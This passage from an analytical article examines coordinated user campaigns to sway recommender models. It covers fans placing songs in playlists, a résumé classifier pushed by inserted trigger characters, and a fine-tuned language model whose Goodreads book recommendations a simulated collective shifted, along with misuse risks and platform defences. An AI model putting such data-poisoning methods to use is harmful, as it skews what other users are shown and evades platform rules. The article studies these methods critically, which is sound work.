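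The 85% figure is of limited use, because a collective with 1% of the playlists could use InClust, which doesn't need outside counts. The figure for 0.1%, or about 1,000 playlists, is more relevant to small artists. At that size, half of DirLoF's amplification is about 8, still more than twice the average for random placement. Groups of 200 depend even more on DirLoF, and they may lose more than half of its amplification if the loss keeps growing as collectives get smaller.

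A real platform also has far more playlists than the simulation. Deezer trained its model on 25 million, so 0.025% would be 6,250 playlists instead of 250. A group with 250 playlists would control only 0.001%, the smallest share in the experiments, where it amounted to 10 playlists. It's unclear whether the share or the absolute number matters more. If it's mainly the share, a few hundred fans would have little effect on a large service.

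Baumann and Mendler-Dünner left developing an app to future work, and no app or live trial seems to have followed. In February 2026, Fedorova and colleagues knew of no large behavioural experiment on how people try to influence what others see.

### Fans aren't a random sample

Unlike the simulated members, an artist's real fans have similar tastes. Similar tastes could help InClust, because members would have more songs in common and could concentrate their placements on fewer anchors. They could also limit the song's reach to listeners with similar playlists. An artist might not mind that, but it would lower the measured amplification, which counts recommendations across all kinds of playlists.

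Karan and colleagues tested the effect of shared taste on a film recommender. They sorted the users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, into ten clusters by taste and formed groups of 10, 20 or 50 users, either from a single cluster or from a mix of all ten. They had members give the top rating to the ten films their group already liked best, then measured how much more often these films appeared in users' top ten.

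Group size mattered much more than shared taste, which made almost no difference to groups promoting films. Shared taste mattered somewhat more for groups trying to push films down, and groups from a single cluster tended to do worse than mixed ones.

This is mildly reassuring for fan groups, but the experiment differs from the playlist study in important ways. The films already had ratings, while the target song is new. The recommender ignores order, so the results can't show whether shared taste affects placement. The dataset also has only 943 users, so even the smallest group made up about 1% of them.

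Theoretical work often assumes random membership too. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, call this assumption neutrality and use it to prove minimum levels of success for groups that influence a classifier. If members' data differ from everyone else's, the guarantees still hold but weaken in proportion to the difference. A weaker guarantee doesn't mean a real fan group would do worse, and the proofs don't cover recommenders.

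### Several groups at once

If the method worked, many artists' fans would use it. In the film experiment, two groups promoting different films helped each other, as did two groups demoting films. But a group promoting films and a group demoting other films interfered with each other, even when their members had very different tastes.

The drop in success of up to 75% that Karan and colleagues found came from a different experiment, with a model that classifies résumés. Two groups each inserted their own unusual character into résumés to get a different job label. The software that prepares text for the model treated the two characters as identical, which neither group could easily have predicted, so the groups gave the model contradictory examples.

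Baumann and Mendler-Dünner didn't test competing groups of fans. If 1,000 artists each had a collective with 250 of the million playlists, and each collective did as well as it would alone, the average recommendation list would include about six of their songs. Those songs would displace others, and as more groups took part, they would increasingly displace each other's songs.

### Boosting content for other people

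Fedorova and colleagues study users who act for the benefit of other users. On TikTok, for example, people have deliberately engaged with books by marginalised authors because they believed the algorithm was suppressing them.

In their model, a table records how interested each user is in each item. The recommender can't learn the whole table, so it keeps only the strongest patterns. It then recommends to each user the item with the highest estimated interest. Suppose most users like only popular items, while a minority likes only niche ones. If the minority's patterns are too weak, the recommender drops them, and it gives the majority their favourites and the minority popular items they don't want.

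Now N majority users pretend to have an interest of η in a niche item whose real fans like nothing else. This is certain to help if two conditions hold:

0 < η < κ

min(σ², η²N + R) − η·A·√n > τ²

The symbols have these meanings:

- κ is the lowest interest that any majority user has in their own favourite item.
- σ is the strength of the weakest majority pattern.
- τ is the strength a pattern must exceed for the recommender to keep it.
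- R is the sum of the squared interests of the niche item's real fans.
- n is the number of popular items.
- A is the members' combined interest in the popular item they like most as a group.

The first condition keeps members' pretended interest below their real interest in their favourites, so they still get good recommendations. In the second condition, more members or a stronger pretence can raise the niche item's pattern above the cutoff. The term with A is subtracted because the members' own tastes can interfere with that pattern.

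When both conditions hold, the niche item's fans get what they want, the majority keep their favourites, and the rest of the minority are no worse off. But this covers only users' interests, and the creators of the popular items previously recommended to the niche fans lose recommendations.

The second condition can't hold if all members have the same favourite popular item. A is then at least Nκ, so the subtracted term is larger than η²N, and R alone is too small to reach the cutoff. Such a group might still succeed, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. But the guarantee is more likely to cover groups with varied tastes, and fans of the same artist may not have them.

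Fedorova and colleagues also argue that the platform can gain. If it values accurate recommendations, it benefits because more users get what they want. If it values engagement, it gains η for every member, because the model counts pretended interest as engagement. This second gain follows directly from how the model defines engagement, and it assumes that members add this activity to what they already do instead of spending less time on other content.

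They suggest their model could explain the playlist results if a song's position is read as a kind of rating. That reading doesn't fit the placement rules well, because under InClust and DirLoF a song's place depends on the neighbouring song, which may be third in one playlist and thirtieth in another.

### The Goodreads experiment

To test the idea on real data, Fedorova and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the reading histories of 85,238 users of the book site Goodreads. For each user, the model had to pick two of four young-adult books from 2015. The user had added two of the books to their shelf, and the other two were random.

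They then simulated a collective of 80% of the users who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books. Each member added one of ten little-known target books to their shelf, along with older books by one, three or seven of the target authors.

When the alternatives were by popular authors, the original model recommended Allan Stratton's book to only 10% of the test users who had shelved it. After the collective acted, using one older book per member, the model recommended the book to all of them. For each of the ten authors, the rate rose to at least 90%. Adding more older books brought no further improvement.

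Overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2%. But accuracy here means getting at least one of the two books right, which random guessing would achieve five times out of six. Each author also had only 10 to 26 test users, all of whom had shelved the target book. A model that recommended the book to everyone would have done just as well, so the test doesn't show that the model learned who wants it.

The collective is also far larger than those in the playlist study, where 0.02% of playlists was enough. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller groups to work too, but they didn't test any because retraining is expensive. The Goodreads result therefore provides little evidence of how much power a few hundred users have.

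Their survey suggests that 80% participation is unrealistic. Of 100 people they recruited online, 32 had tried to influence other people's feeds. Twenty had engaged with something to promote it, most of them to support creators or sources they liked, and 20 had avoided something to limit its spread. The survey asked whether people had ever done this, not whether they had coordinated with others. But a campaign joined by even a small fraction of these people would be large enough for the playlist strategies.

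### Free-riding and misuse

Fans can enjoy the artist's success without taking part, which economists call free-riding, and one playlist more or less hardly matters. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner hope that people will join anyway because adding one song takes so little effort, but they leave a full analysis of incentives to future work.

Low turnout would reduce a campaign's reach, but less than proportionally. In the simulations, DirLoF got 28% as many recommendations with 200 playlists as with 1,000. Organisers could also check public playlists to see who had added the song. But members would have to place it correctly and leave it there until the platform retrained its model, which may be harder than getting them to agree to take part.

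Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that popular artists could also use the method and reinforce inequality. Fans of stars already organise. In a summary of their research, Karan and colleagues mention Taylor Swift fans who promote new versions of her songs. The table shows how much a small and a large group would gain, based on the playlist study's averages for one collective at a time.

| Playlists with the song | Ordinary song | Song placed by a collective |
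|---|---|---|
| 250 | in 0.016% of recommendation lists | in 0.6% |
| 20,000 | in 3.6% | in 20% |

The star's song gains far more places than the small artist's, and other artists lose those places. But the ratio between the two songs' places shrinks from about 230 to 1 for ordinary songs to about 32 to 1 if both groups of fans use the method. Whether the method increases or reduces inequality therefore depends on how inequality is measured and on whether small artists' fans organise as readily as stars' fans.

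Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also warn that someone who owns many playlists could act alone and use the method for private gain. They offer no safeguard and say that how to design mechanisms that discourage malicious use is an open question.

### What platforms can do

The simplest technical defence is to use a recommender that ignores song order, though the platform would lose whatever accuracy it gains from that order. Baumann concedes that the strategies are "not universally optimal" and that other approaches would probably work better on such models. Another option is differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any one person's data. Battiloro and colleagues cite research showing that it can make collective action less effective. Such training could be a particular problem for DirLoF, which relies on single placements having a large effect.

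Platforms can also ban the practice, but their rules focus on fake streams. *Stream manipulation* (2023), from France's National Music Centre (CNM), defines manipulation as the artificial creation of plays to earn money, climb the charts or sway a recommender. The playlist strategies are also meant to sway a recommender, but they don't create plays. Deezer (2025) states in a company filing that it pays no royalties on streams when it detects manipulation of any kind. Its *Offer Terms and Conditions of Use* list creating and sharing playlists as ordinary features. Adding a song to one's own playlist therefore doesn't seem to fall under Deezer's rule on streams, though playing it on repeat to raise its numbers might.

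An app to coordinate fans would be riskier. Spotify's *Developer Policy* forbids apps to inflate play counts or "otherwise manipulate the Spotify Service" by any means. Apps also need permission to be solely about one artist. An app that told fans where to insert a song would probably break the first rule, and one for a single artist could break both. Spotify can revoke an app's access. The developer policy wouldn't apply to fans who coordinated in a group chat and edited their playlists by hand, but a platform could cover them with equally broad rules for listeners.

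Definitions of manipulation vary between platforms, according to IMPALA's *Streaming Manipulation Guidance for Members*, written for independent record labels. This leaves fans unsure of what is allowed, and the artist could be punished for their mistake. Spotify's *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams* says that if stream manipulation is confirmed, the company may withhold royalties and remove the song from Spotify playlists, and the artist's distributor may take the music off streaming services altogether. CNM notes that manipulation can happen without the artist's consent. If a platform treated playlist campaigns the same way, a few overeager fans could harm an unknown artist more than the extra recommendations would help.
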